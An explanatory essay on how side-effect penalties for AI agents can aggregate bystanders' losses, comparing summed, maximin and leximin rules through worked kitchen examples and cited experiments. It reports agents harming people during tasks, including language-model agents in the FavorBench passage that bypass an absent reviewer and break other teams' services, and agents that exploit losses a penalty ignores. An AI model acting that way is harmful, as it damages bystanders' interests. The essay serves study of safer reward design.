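# Maximin and leximin penalties for an AI agent's harm to bystanders: neglect of other losses, leveling down, and repairs

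## How an AI agent is penalized for harm to bystanders

A side-effect penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when its actions leave bystanders worse off. Bystanders are everyone the agent's actions affect, including other AI agents, except the person or organization it works for. The method comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. To write such a penalty, a designer has to measure each bystander's loss and then combine the losses. The obvious way is to add them up. An alternative is to count only the largest loss, which protects whoever would suffer most but gives the agent no reason to avoid any smaller loss.

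### Why a narrow task leads to harm

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot chef in the shared kitchen of a university dorm. If its designers reward it only for cooking dinner quickly, it has no reason to wash the pans, leave some milk for the next student, or keep nuts away from the board that a student with a severe allergy will use. Neglecting these things doesn't lower its reward, and doing some of them takes time.

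Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so an agent may disrupt them badly for even a tiny advantage at its task. They also expected side effects to be bad on average, since the existing state of things often reflects what people want.

The harm can be minor. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that obeys every traffic rule but drenches pedestrians, because driving fast through puddles is optimal if only travel time counts. It also mentions a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, which smeared the mess around the house.

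Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list in advance all the bad outcomes an agent should be forbidden to cause. A general ban on irreversible change doesn't work either, because some ordinary tasks require it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A penalty is more flexible because it can be large enough to outweigh the few seconds an agent saves by walking through a vase, but too small to outweigh the reward for making the omelette.

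A designer can penalize an agent for changing its environment or for harming people. Amodei and colleagues regarded avoiding side effects as a stand-in for what people really care about, which is that the agent doesn't damage anyone's interests. If everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to avoid it. An experiment by Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, shows that a penalty for change can discourage an agent from helping someone. Their agent moved around a small grid towards a goal, with a breakable vat in its way. When it earned reward only for reaching the goal quickly, 3.8% of vats survived; with a penalty for changing the environment, 99.5% did. Then the experimenters put a trapped person inside the vat. The agent without the penalty freed the person in 98.7% of episodes, because the vat blocked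 the shortest path. The agent with the penalty walked around the vat and freed the person in 0.3% of episodes. To restore the rescues, Tong and colleagues had to add a separate reward for helping others. A penalty on bystanders' losses wouldn't have discouraged the rescue unless somebody minded losing the vat.

### Measuring one bystander's loss

A state, s, is a full description of the situation at one moment, including what is in the fridge, which pans are clean, and where the robot stands. The task reward, r, is what the agent earns for its own assignment, here the dinner. A value function, V, gives the total reward someone can expect from a given state onwards, usually with later rewards discounted. Each bystander i has a value function, Vᵢ. For a student who wants to bake tomorrow, Vᵢ(s) is high if there is milk in the fridge in state s and low if the robot has finished it.

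A bystander's baseline, bᵢ, is the value against which the designer measures the loss, for example Vᵢ in the state before the robot started. The loss is how far the bystander's expected future value falls below that:

Lᵢ = max(0, bᵢ − Vᵢ(s))

The "max" counts every gain as a loss of zero, so the term penalizes the robot for worsening someone's prospects but doesn't reward it for improving them. Krakovna and colleagues call this a truncated difference.

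The simplest baseline is the starting state, but things also change without the agent, and it is then penalized for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. An agent penalized for any irreversible change since the start takes the dish off the belt so that nobody can eat it, a behavior they call interference.

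Comparing instead with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removes that incentive but can create another. In a second toy world, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, a penalty on any departure from that outcome gives the agent a reason to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Counting only losses removes this reason, because a saved vase is a gain. But by this measure, an agent that saves a student's milk from spoiling and then uses it up has caused no loss. Krakovna and colleagues propose comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step, and following both branches forward so that delayed damage counts.

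### Combining the losses

With the losses in hand, the agent's total reward has this general form:

total reward = r − β · A(L₁, …, Lₙ)

Here n is the number of bystanders and A is the aggregate, the rule that turns their n losses into one number. The multiplier β is called the caring coefficient. The name comes from *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), which added the expected future rewards of others to an agent's own. At β = 0 the agent ignores the bystanders, and as β rises it gives up more of its task reward to reduce their losses.

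Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that the right balance between the task and its side effects depends on how much harm the users will tolerate, and that it is harder to find when the two are measured in different units. β therefore can't be derived from mathematics alone. Losses must also be comparable between bystanders. Unless a loss of 10 means roughly the same for one student as for another, both the total and the largest loss are meaningless. *Be Considerate* lists this problem among its limitations and offers no general solution.

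The summed penalty uses the total:

A = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ

The maximin penalty uses only the largest loss:

A = max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ)

"Maximin" is short for maximizing the minimum, even though the formula takes the maximum loss. The name comes from welfare economics, which counts benefits rather than losses. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) gives the two standard ways to score a society: the utilitarian score is the sum of everyone's utility, and the "Rawlsian" score, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is the utility of the worst-off person. If each loss is written as a negative benefit, maximizing the smallest benefit is the same as minimizing the largest loss.

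The maximin penalty doesn't exactly match Rawls's rule, because the penalty concerns how far people fall rather than how well off they end up. A rich bystander can lose the most and still finish ahead of everyone else, and the penalty will protect that person first. The two coincide if every bystander has the same baseline and nobody ends up above it.

Leximin, short for lexicographic maximin, starts from the largest loss too, but it breaks ties. Hartman, Baghel and colleagues (2025), in *Fairly Wired*, define it for the problem of sharing scarce electricity among households: first make the smallest share as large as possible, then, without giving that up, the second smallest, and so on. For losses, sort each outcome's list from largest to smallest and write L₍₁₎ for the largest, L₍₂₎ for the next, down to L₍ₙ₎. Outcome x is better than outcome y if, at the first position k where the two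 lists differ,

L₍ₖ₎(x) < L₍ₖ₎(y)

If the lists never differ, the outcomes tie. It doesn't matter which bystander occupies which position. This rule ranks outcomes but doesn't produce a number that a designer can multiply by β, so a leximin penalty doesn't yet fit the general form.

The formalism gives no reason to prefer one of these aggregates over the others. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions* notes that any way of combining people's welfare rests on a value judgment. A designer can, however, work out how an agent would behave under each aggregate.

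### Ten bystanders and four options

Suppose Ana and nine other students will use the kitchen after the robot, which has four options for dinner. In option A, it uses up Ana's food and nobody else's. Ana loses 10 and the task reward is 20. In option B, it uses up Ana's food and most of the other nine students' food, which saves some time and raises the task reward to 21. Ana loses 10 and the others lose 9 each. In option C, it takes the same amount from all ten students. Each loses 8 and the task reward is 20. In option D, it does nothing, so nobody loses anything and the task reward is 0.

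| Option | Task reward | Ana's loss | Loss of each of the other nine | Total loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 21 | 10 | 9 | 91 | 10 |
| C | 20 | 8 | 8 | 80 | 8 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This comparison ranks the options by harm alone, without the task reward. By total loss, D is best, followed by A, C and B. By largest loss, D is best and C is second, while A and B tie, even though nine more people lose nearly as much as Ana in B and lose nothing in A. Krakovna and colleagues objected to an older penalty with a similar fault, which was the same whether the agent broke one vase or a hundred. Leximin keeps C ahead of A because C's largest loss is 8 and A's is 10. It also ranks A ahead of B because the second-largest loss is 0 in A and 9 in B.

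The caring coefficient β determines whether the robot cooks at all. Option A's total loss equals its largest loss, so its total reward is 20 − 10β under either the summed or the maximin penalty. At β = 1 the reward is 10, which is better than doing nothing (option D). Above β = 2 it is negative, and D is better. Once β is large enough, the rewards for B and C are also negative, and the robot does nothing. So a designer can't make up for a poor aggregate by raising the coefficient indefinitely.

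### A penalty on language-model agents

Much of the work on side-effect penalties has used grid worlds. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that, for agents built on language models, researchers have mostly studied side effects in evaluation rather than in training. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tried a penalty on such agents, but they stated it in the agents' instructions and did not train the agents on it.

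The FavorBench benchmark consists of small shared code repositories. Two agents work in each repository on separate tasks, with no common reward. One agent needs a change to a file that belongs to the other. Such changes must go through a reviewer, but after two warm-up tasks the reviewer is no longer available. The agent that owns the file can then bypass the review and make the change as a favor. The bystanders are absent teams whose services depend on the same files and who take no part in the conversation.

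Choudhury and colleagues use the term "trap tasks" for tasks in which the obvious change breaks an absent team's service, but a more careful one does the job and harms nobody. In one task, the requester needed a larger page size. The owner could raise the limit from 100 to 1,000 for every service in the repository, or add a separate setting for the requester alone. A change counted as harmful if an absent team's tests failed afterwards and undoing the change fixed them.

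Across four models, 43.7% of the favors on trap tasks were harmful. Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost always found the careful change, and at most 1.4% of its favors did harm. The rates for the other three models ranged from 25% to 75%.

Choudhury and colleagues then tested the penalty on one model, GPT-6-Luna, using 200 trap tasks with the penalty and 200 without it. The agents earned 10 points for each of their own tests that passed and, under the penalty, lost 10 points for each of the absent teams' tests that failed. This is a summed penalty with a caring coefficient of about 1, if one failed test is the unit of loss.

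With the penalty, the harmful share of favors fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of tasks with a favor fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. The owners did 155 favors without the penalty, of which 68 were harmful, and 141 with it, of which 34 were harmful. Harmless favors rose from 87 to 107, so although the agents helped less overall, they quite often found the careful change instead of the harmful one.

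It is unclear how much of this the lost points caused, because the penalty came with information. Before each task, the agents received a record of how many of the absent teams' tests had failed so far. In a separate condition, the agents lost no points but received an automatic report of the failures and the files that caused them. The harmful share fell to 25.5%, about as far as under the penalty, and favors rose to 82.5% of tasks. A more precise report, which identified the exact edit at fault, brought the harmful share down to 20.7%. But the record that accompanied the penalty was much sparser than these reports, so the points may well have had some effect of their own. With one model and 20 runs per condition, the effect of the feedback is hard to separate from that of the lost points.

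Choudhury and colleagues tested only a sum, so their experiment also provides little evidence about which aggregate to use. Their rule penalizes the agents as much for breaking a second team's service as for breaking the first. If it had counted only the harm to the worst-hit team, the second breakage would have added no penalty as long as it was no worse than the first.

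## Writing a penalty on the largest loss

To penalize an agent for the largest loss it causes, a designer has to decide when to apply the penalty, which baseline to measure losses against, and how to average over chance. Alamdari and colleagues made most of these choices in the published version of *Be Considerate* (2022). Their formula is a good starting point, although it doesn't penalize the largest loss.

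### The considerate reward

In their setting, one agent acts first and the others wait. When it reaches a terminal state, in which its own activity is over, the others carry on from there, and each follows a fixed policy that the first agent can't change. This suits a robot that cooks dinner and then leaves the kitchen to the students. At every step before the last, the agent earns α₁ · r, its ordinary reward times a coefficient. On the last step it earns

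α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · F(s′)

Here s′ is the final state, γ is the discount factor, and F measures how well the others can expect to do from s′ onwards. Both α₁ and α₂ are caring coefficients. If α₁ is 1, α₂ plays the role of β.

The agent is unsure what the others want, so it works with a set of possible value functions and gives each one a probability, P(V). Each function can stand for a different bystander or for a different guess about the same bystander. Alamdari and colleagues offer three definitions of F, where s₀ is the starting state:

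- Expected future return: F = Σ P(V) · V(s′)
- Worst-case future return: F = the smallest V(s′) among all V with P(V) > 0
- Penalize negative change: F = Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀))

With the expected and worst-case versions, the agent can earn more by improving other people's prospects. The negative-change version caps each value at its starting level, so improvements earn nothing. That makes it equivalent to a summed penalty. The smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀) equals V(s₀) minus the loss, and V(s₀) doesn't depend on what the agent does. Leaving discounting aside, the agent therefore maximizes F by minimizing the average loss. With ten equally likely bystanders, the average is a tenth of the total, so α₂ has to be ten times β to produce the same penalty.

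The cap prevents a gain for one student from offsetting a loss for another, but gains and losses can still offset each other within one student's value function. In their 2021 preprint, Alamdari and colleagues observe that the agent might do harm and then just enough good to make up for it. For example, the robot could finish a student's milk and leave bread worth the same to that student, which may be acceptable.

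Applying the penalty at the end creates a different problem, because an agent that expects a penalty on finishing may prefer never to finish. Alamdari and colleagues proved that this can't happen if there is no discounting, every step gives the agent a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish. An agent that never finishes then accumulates unlimited negative reward, which is worse than any penalty at the end. They proved this for the expected-return version, but the argument only requires the final penalty to be finite, so it also covers a penalty on the largest loss.

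### From the lowest value to the largest loss

The worst-case version resembles maximin, but like Rawls's rule it compares levels of value instead of losses. Suppose the robot uses Ana's food and her value drops from 100 to 90, while Ben, who can rarely afford groceries, has a value of 20 before and after. The lowest value is 20 either way, so the agent incurs no penalty for Ana's loss. Capping each value at its starting level doesn't change this, because the minimum is still 20. To penalize the largest loss, the designer has to subtract each person's baseline before taking the worst case. Then Ana's loss is 10, Ben's is 0, and the agent is penalized for a loss of 10. The negative-change version can skip this subtraction because it uses a sum, in which the baselines only add a constant.

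The worst-case version also takes its minimum over guesses as well as over people. A guess with a probability of 1% counts as fully as one with a probability of 90%. Alamdari and colleagues suggest that this may be desirable for avoiding rare disasters, but it isn't a way of being fair between people. For that, the designer should average the guesses about each person and only then compare the people. The preprint includes a reward of this kind, which the authors call "Rawlsian". On finishing, the agent receives its own reward plus

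γ · minᵢ (αᵢ · expected return of agent i)

The published version describes this idea in only one sentence. Alamdari and colleagues suggested it again in 2024, when they restated their approach as a contribution to pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems respect the diversity of human values. They didn't test it in any of the three papers.

The placement of the coefficients in that formula matters, because raising a person's coefficient can shift the agent's attention away from them. If Ana's expected return is 10 and Ben's is 20, the agent attends to Ana. Tripling Ana's coefficient, presumably to protect her more, turns her 10 into 30, and the agent then attends to Ben. The problem doesn't arise when returns are negative, as in grid worlds where every step has a reward of -1. Losses are never negative, so a designer who wants to give some bystanders extra weight can safely multiply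 their losses before taking the maximum.

Without discounting or extra weights, the maximin penalty gives

total reward = r − β · maxᵢ max(0, Vᵢ(s₀) − Vᵢ(s′))

where r is now the task reward for the whole episode and Vᵢ is the average over the guesses about bystander i. Averaging first lets a possible gain cancel a possible loss. If moving the salt is equally likely to help a student by 10 or to hurt that student by 10, the loss is 0. The negative-change version applies its cap to each guess separately and would put the expected loss at 5. That is the more cautious choice, and probably the better one if the guesses are poor.

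### Two experiments

Alamdari and colleagues compared their rewards in a grid world with six agents and a doll. The agents enter one at a time, each from its own entry point. Each wants to play with the doll and leave the way it came, and every step costs 1. Agent 1 goes first, with a coefficient of 1 on its own reward and 10 on the others' prospects. Where it leaves the doll depends on the reward:

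| Agent 1's reward | Where it leaves the doll |
|---|---|
| Its own reward only | Nowhere; it takes the doll away |
| Plus expected return | As close as possible to most of the agents |
| Plus worst-case return | Where the distance to the furthest agent is smallest |
| Plus negative change | Where it found the doll |
| Plus its own future return, following Krakovna and colleagues | At its own entry point |

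Under the negative-change version, agent 1 leaves the doll where it is because moving it would make agent 6 worse off. The other agents would benefit from the move, but this version gives their gains no weight. Under the worst-case version, which depends on levels rather than losses, agent 1 moves the doll anyway.

The experiment can't distinguish a summed penalty from a maximin penalty. If the doll stays where it was, nobody loses anything, so the total loss and the largest loss are both zero. The experiment could distinguish them only if every useful option harmed somebody.

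*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2024) tests a rule about the worst-off agent. Four agents forage for berries on a grid and can throw berries to one another. An agent gains 0.4 when it raises the lowest well-being in the group, and loses 0.4 when it could have done so but chose another action. An agent's well-being is roughly how much longer it can live on its health and its berries. In a scenario where each agent has its own plot and some plots grow more berries than others, the lowest well-being averaged 10.8 for agents trained with the rule and 7.2 for agents trained without it. Total well-being was also higher with the rule, at 59.8 compared with 51.5.

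So protecting the worst-off needn't reduce the total, at least when the better-off can help at little loss to themselves. But the result is weak evidence about a penalty on losses. Woodgate and colleagues reward agents for helping, and the reward is 0.4 whether the lowest well-being changes a little or a lot. All four of their agents also follow the rule, whereas a robot chef can't assume the students will.

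### Averaging over chance

When an action has uncertain results, "the largest loss" can mean two things. The expected largest loss, E[maxᵢ Lᵢ], is the average, over possible outcomes, of the largest loss in each outcome. The largest expected loss, maxᵢ E[Lᵢ], is the highest average loss that any one person faces. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) notes that a sum of losses doesn't require this choice, because expectation is linear and so averaging before or after adding gives the same answer.

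Suppose the robot must either toss a coin to decide which of two students loses 10 or take 7 from one particular student for certain.

| Option | Expected largest loss | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A coin decides who loses 10 | 10 | 5 |
| One student loses 7 for certain | 7 | 7 |

Somebody loses 10 however the coin lands, so the expected largest loss is 10. Before the toss, each student's expected loss is 5, so the largest expected loss is 5. An agent that minimizes the expected largest loss therefore chooses the loss of 7, while one that minimizes the largest expected loss tosses the coin.

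Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, give a similar example about placing a facility for two people who are a distance of 2 apart. If a coin flip decides whose location gets the facility, each person's expected distance from it is 1, the same as if it were at the midpoint, but one of them always ends up 2 away. The paper also shows that the expected largest loss is never below the largest expected loss. This is because the largest loss in every outcome is at least as big as Ana's, so its average is at least as big as her average, and the same holds for everyone else.

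The 2022 formula mostly computes the expected version. The agent receives F in whichever final state it reaches, and reinforcement learning then averages over episodes, so the worst case is taken before the average. A largest-loss penalty built the same way penalizes the robot for a loss of 10 if the coin lands before the robot finishes.

The value functions already average over chance events that happen after the robot stops. Suppose the robot uses one of two milk cartons and leaves the other for whichever of two students arrives first. If missing out lowers a student's value by 10 and each is equally likely to be late, each student's expected value has fallen by 5 when the robot stops, so the robot is penalized for a loss of 5. It could therefore halve its penalty by letting chance decide who misses out instead of deciding itself. This didn't affect the experiments in *Be Considerate*,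 because Alamdari and colleagues used only deterministic environments. A designer could remove the incentive by continuing the simulation until the students have had their turn and measuring the losses then.

Some work on fairness in machine learning favors averaging each party's returns before comparing the parties. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) considers maximizing the lowest expected return among several parties with different preferences. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that designers should optimize the welfare of expected returns, because optimizing expected welfare can't guarantee fairness.

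However, a lottery can make the largest expected loss small while someone still bears the full loss. If the robot picks one of the ten students at random each evening and uses up that student's food, each student's expected loss is 1. At β = 1 the penalty falls from 10 to 1, though somebody still loses 10 every evening. Over a long period the turns even out, and the students might well think this fair, but an equal chance of a severe allergic reaction would be little comfort to the student who had one.

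The two measures can differ greatly. *Fair Division of Lotteries* describes an allocation that is envy-free in expectation, meaning that nobody would expect to do better with someone else's share, but has less than a 1% chance of being envy-free once the results are known. Another allocation is not envy-free in expectation but has a 99% chance of being envy-free afterwards. *Fair Prophets* (2026) finds that the two orders also lead to sharply different outcomes when a budget has to be shared out before later recipients' gains are known.

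The expected largest loss is practical to use because standard reinforcement learning can train on it. It is an ordinary expected reward, which the agent can receive at the end of each episode. The welfare of expected returns, as *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* points out, can't be split into rewards for single steps. The expected largest loss is also the safer default when a single loss could be severe.

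### Scoring the four options

None of the robot's four dinner options involves chance, so both orders give the same scores. Only Ana loses food in A, all ten students do in B and C, and nobody does in D. At β = 1 the total rewards are:

| Option | Task reward | Total reward, maximin penalty | Total reward, summed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| B | 21 | 21 − 10 = 11 | 21 − 91 = −70 |
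| C | 20 | 20 − 8 = 12 | 20 − 80 = −60 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot chooses C under the maximin penalty and A under the summed penalty. B ranks second under the maximin penalty but last under the summed penalty.

Changing β doesn't make the two penalties equivalent. With the maximin penalty, the robot chooses B if β is below 0.5, C if it is between 0.5 and 2.5, and D above that. It never chooses A, because B has the same largest loss and earns one point more. With the summed penalty, the robot chooses B only if β is below 1/81, or about 0.012. It chooses A if β is between 1/81 and 2, and D above that.

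### The case for maximin

Both the summed penalty and the maximin penalty limit how much any one student can lose. As long as the robot has the option of doing nothing, which harms no one, it won't accept an option with a negative total reward, so no student can lose more than the task reward divided by β. Supporters of maximin can say that it does more to limit the largest loss when the robot chooses among the remaining options. Suppose that, for the same task reward, either one student loses 50 or all ten lose 6 each. With a summed penalty, the robot lets the one student lose 50, because the alternative adds up to 60. With a maximin penalty, it takes 6 from everyone. Many people would agree that nobody should have to lose 50 so that nine others can avoid losing 6.

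Political philosophers have defended a similar idea, Rawls's difference principle, which calls for distributing income and wealth in the way that most benefits the least advantaged. In *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Otsuka (2025) finds the best argument for it in a question the worse-off could ask the better-off: how can you justify gaining still more at our expense, when you would be ahead of us anyway?

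This argument owes much to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. On that view, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it, given others' reasons. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) says that an agent who meets this standard can tell anyone who objects that their reasons counted as much as everyone else's. Objections belong to individuals, so nine students' small objections don't add up to one large one. Ana can object to option A because she loses 10 when the robot could have kept every loss to 8 or less, but no student has a similar objection to option C.

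Scanlon assesses principles rather than single acts, partly because small effects on one person add up. If the robot takes 1 from Ana on each of a hundred evenings and the baseline resets every evening, her measured loss never exceeds 1. To protect her, the designer has to measure her loss over the whole time the robot works there.

One objection to maximin uses Rawls's own veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. If the ten students don't know which of them will be Ana, each expects to lose 1 under option A and 8 under option C, so all ten would choose A. Otsuka accepts that self-interested people with an equal chance of being anyone would maximize their average prospects, but denies that this determines what is fair. He thinks this reasoning treats separate people as if they were possible futures of a single person.

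Otsuka illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A family can move to the city, where a healthy child's welfare would be 20 and a disabled child's 10, or to a suburb, where they would be 25 and 6. The suburb has the higher total, but Otsuka favors the city because the disabled child is worse off to begin with. If there were only one child, with an even chance of being healthy or disabled, he would choose the suburb, where the child's expected welfare would be 15.5, compared with 15 in the city.

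A second objection comes from contractualism itself. Otsuka holds that the strength of a person's complaint depends partly on how much better off they would have been under the alternative. Ana is 2 worse off in A than in C, but each of the other nine students is 8 worse off in C than in A. By that measure the strongest complaint is against C, so the robot should choose A, even without adding up the nine students' losses. The maximin penalty favors C only because it measures each loss from a fixed baseline rather than against the other options.

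Otsuka also counts how low the worst-off person ends up and how unequal the result is. If all ten students start from the same level, both considerations favor C, in which everyone loses 8, over one student losing 10. But it is hard to argue that they outweigh the difference between complaints of 8 and 2. The case for maximin is much stronger when one loss is far larger than the others. If one student would lose 50 unless all ten lose 6, that student's complaint is 44 and nobody else's is more than 6, so the maximin penalty and the comparison of complaints favor the same option.

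## Testing whether the agent ignores every loss below the largest

The maximin penalty works well in that last case because the robot can still prevent the loss of 50. If one student will lose 50 whatever the robot does, the penalty does not protect the other nine from losses below 50.

### How the other losses become free

Take one of the nine, Ben, and write M for the largest loss among everybody else. If Ben loses x, the penalty is β · max(M, x), so Ben's loss adds

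β · max(0, x − M)

A student's loss x adds nothing to the penalty until it passes M, the largest loss among the others. The same holds for every other student, even when they all lose at once. If Ana must lose L, the other n − 1 students can each lose up to L, for a total of (n − 1) · L, without increasing the penalty. An agent that maximizes its reward will impose those losses for any gain in task reward, however small.

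With ten students and a loss of 10 for Ana, the robot can cause the other nine students up to 90 in total losses without increasing the penalty. In option B, it causes 81 of those losses to gain one more unit of task reward than in option A.

If nobody has lost anything yet, the agent can't harm anyone without raising the penalty, because the first unit of loss raises the maximum above zero. The fault therefore appears only when some loss is unavoidable, or when the task is valuable enough to justify one. A designer can also trigger it by accident. Suppose the baseline is the starting state and Ana's fish goes bad overnight, lowering her value by 10. The largest loss is now 10, so the robot can take up to 10 from each of the others without raising the penalty. Using inaction as the baseline prevents this, but it doesn't help with estimation errors. If the robot's model always puts one student's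 loss at 30, everyone else can lose up to 30 with no added penalty.

### Why a higher caring coefficient doesn't help

Under the maximin penalty, the total rewards for A and B are

A: 20 − 10β

B: 21 − 10β

B scores 1 more than A at every value of the caring coefficient β, so no value of β will make the robot choose A. When two options have the same largest loss, their penalties cancel and their scores differ only by their task rewards. If C isn't available, the robot chooses B until β reaches 2.1 and does nothing above that.

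The proof relies only on the penalty being a function of the largest loss. Squaring the largest loss, or forbidding any option in which someone loses more than 10, leaves B ahead by the same 1. Weighting individual students' losses only changes which harms the robot ignores. If the designer multiplies the losses of the other nine by 1.2, B's largest weighted loss becomes 10.8, and the robot prefers A to B once β is above 1.25. But the penalty is also 10.8 if only one of the nine loses 9, so once the robot has harmed one of them, harming the other eight as much adds no penalty.

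In an experiment by Alamdari and colleagues, raising the coefficient changed an agent's behavior. Two agents, one after the other, had to make a box in a factory that had only one key. When the coefficient on the second agent's prospects was 0, the first agent left without returning the key, and the second couldn't make its box. With a small positive coefficient, the first agent returned the key and lost little reward by doing so. With a large one, it also carried materials to the factory for the second agent, which lowered its own reward so much that the average reward of the two fell. But testing whether an agent ignores every loss below the largest requires at least two bystanders, and this experiment had only one, so the total loss and the largest loss were the same number.

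### Maximin satisfies weak Pareto but not strong Pareto

Economists call these two requirements weak Pareto and strong Pareto, after Vilfredo Pareto. Under weak Pareto, one outcome must rank below another if everyone is worse off in the first. Strong Pareto also requires this ranking if someone is worse off in the first and no one is better off.

The maximin penalty satisfies weak Pareto. If every bystander loses more in outcome y than in outcome x, then the person with the largest loss in x loses even more in y, so the largest loss in y exceeds the largest loss in x. The penalty violates strong Pareto. Nine students lose more in B than in A and no student loses less, but the penalty is the same for both.

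Maximin ranks the needlessly harmful outcome equal to the other one, so the task reward decides between them. In B, the robot's owner at least gets dinner slightly sooner. But if B's task reward were 20, the same as A's, nobody would gain from B, nine people would lose 81 between them, and the robot would have no reason to avoid it. Which of the two it learned to choose would depend on accidents of training. Leximin breaks the tie in favor of A, and so does adding a small share of the total loss to the penalty.

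Even weak Pareto holds only for losses. If one option raises every student's prospects by 5 and another raises them by 3, every loss is zero under both, so the two tie. The summed penalty has the same limitation.

Weak Pareto is easy to satisfy. *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) shows that if an option's losses are all equal and no alternative lowers every one of them, that option minimizes the largest loss. Among the three options that produce a dinner, option C qualifies, even though A would spare nine of the ten students entirely.

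### The missing learning signal

If one bystander's loss is strictly the largest, a small change in that loss changes the penalty by β per unit. A small change in any other loss changes it by nothing:

∂(penalty)/∂Lᵢ = β if Lᵢ is the largest loss, and 0 if it is below the largest

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by comparing the rewards of different episodes. If Ana loses 10 in two episodes, and Ben loses 9 in one and 2 in the other, the penalty is the same in both. More training won't help, because when Ana loses 10, the penalty is the same for any smaller loss to Ben. But the task reward still varies, so if finishing Ben's milk saves time, the agent gets more reward for doing it, and training reinforces the habit.

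When losses vary by chance, the penalty can still respond to the losses of a bystander who is not usually the worst-hit. Suppose Ana loses 10 on nine evenings out of ten and nothing on the tenth, when she is away, while Ben loses 6 every evening and nobody else loses anything. Ben's loss is then the largest on one evening in ten, so reducing it by 1 lowers the expected largest loss by 0.1. In general, a bystander's loss counts in proportion to how often that bystander is the worst-hit. This is true only if the designer penalizes the expected largest loss. If the designer instead penalizes the largest expected loss, the penalty depends on Ana's expected loss of 9, and Ben's loss has no effect as long as it stays below 9.

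A close parallel in classifier training is group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which minimizes a model's error on the group of people for whom it performs worst. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes its basic loop: compute the error for every group, pick the group with the highest, update the model on that group's examples only, and repeat. The full algorithm shifts weight between the groups more gradually.

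In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) show that training only on the group with the highest error can leave the worst group with more test error than a method that considers all groups. They trained a simple classifier on three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples, after flipping 20% of the training labels in one of the two larger groups. The model couldn't fit the wrong labels, so that group always had the highest error, and Group DRO trained on it alone. On test data, the worst group's error (measured as cross-entropy) was 0.35 with Group DRO. It was 0.25 with their method, which favors the groups whose examples do most to reduce the average error across all groups. In a similar experiment with images of handwritten digits and a larger network, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with Group DRO and 88.8% with their method.

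The group with the flipped labels is like a student whose loss the robot can't reduce. The comparison is imperfect because groups that share a classifier can benefit from each other's data, while sparing Ben's milk doesn't help Ana.

### Needless error in classifiers

*Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) recommends minimizing the worst group's error instead of equalizing the groups' errors, because equalizing can require making the model worse for one group without making it better for any other. But minimizing the worst group's error can still leave other groups with more error than necessary. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, point out that when there are more than two groups, many models may achieve the lowest possible worst-group error, yet their errors on the other groups can differ by arbitrarily large amounts.

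Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, deal with this by requiring the classifier to be Pareto-efficient, which means that no other available classifier does at least as well for every group and better for one. Among the efficient classifiers, they choose the one with the lowest worst-group error. They find it by minimizing a weighted sum of the groups' errors and adjusting the weights to reduce the highest error. Every weight stays above zero, so every group has some influence on the training.

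One of their tests used clinical notes to predict which intensive-care patients would die. They divided the patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether they survived. The smallest group made up 0.4% of the data and the largest 57%.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize average error | 89.5% | 19.0% |
| Sample all groups equally | 79.4% | 66.8% |
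| Minimax Pareto fairness | 76.2% | 72.6% |

So a designer can require efficiency and still get good results for the worst group. The experiment doesn't measure how much needless error that requirement removed, because Martinez and colleagues didn't run plain worst-group training on these patients for comparison.

More recent papers disagree about whether plain worst-group training is efficient. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) states that worst-group training guarantees only weak Pareto optimality, so it may select a model that another model beats for some groups and matches for the rest. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) states that worst-group training always produces efficient models. It also cites a guarantee for models that minimize a weighted sum of the groups' errors, but this guarantee can fail if some weights are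 zero, and a worst-group objective may put all its weight on one group. The claim that worst-group training always produces efficient models is therefore too strong, as A and B show.

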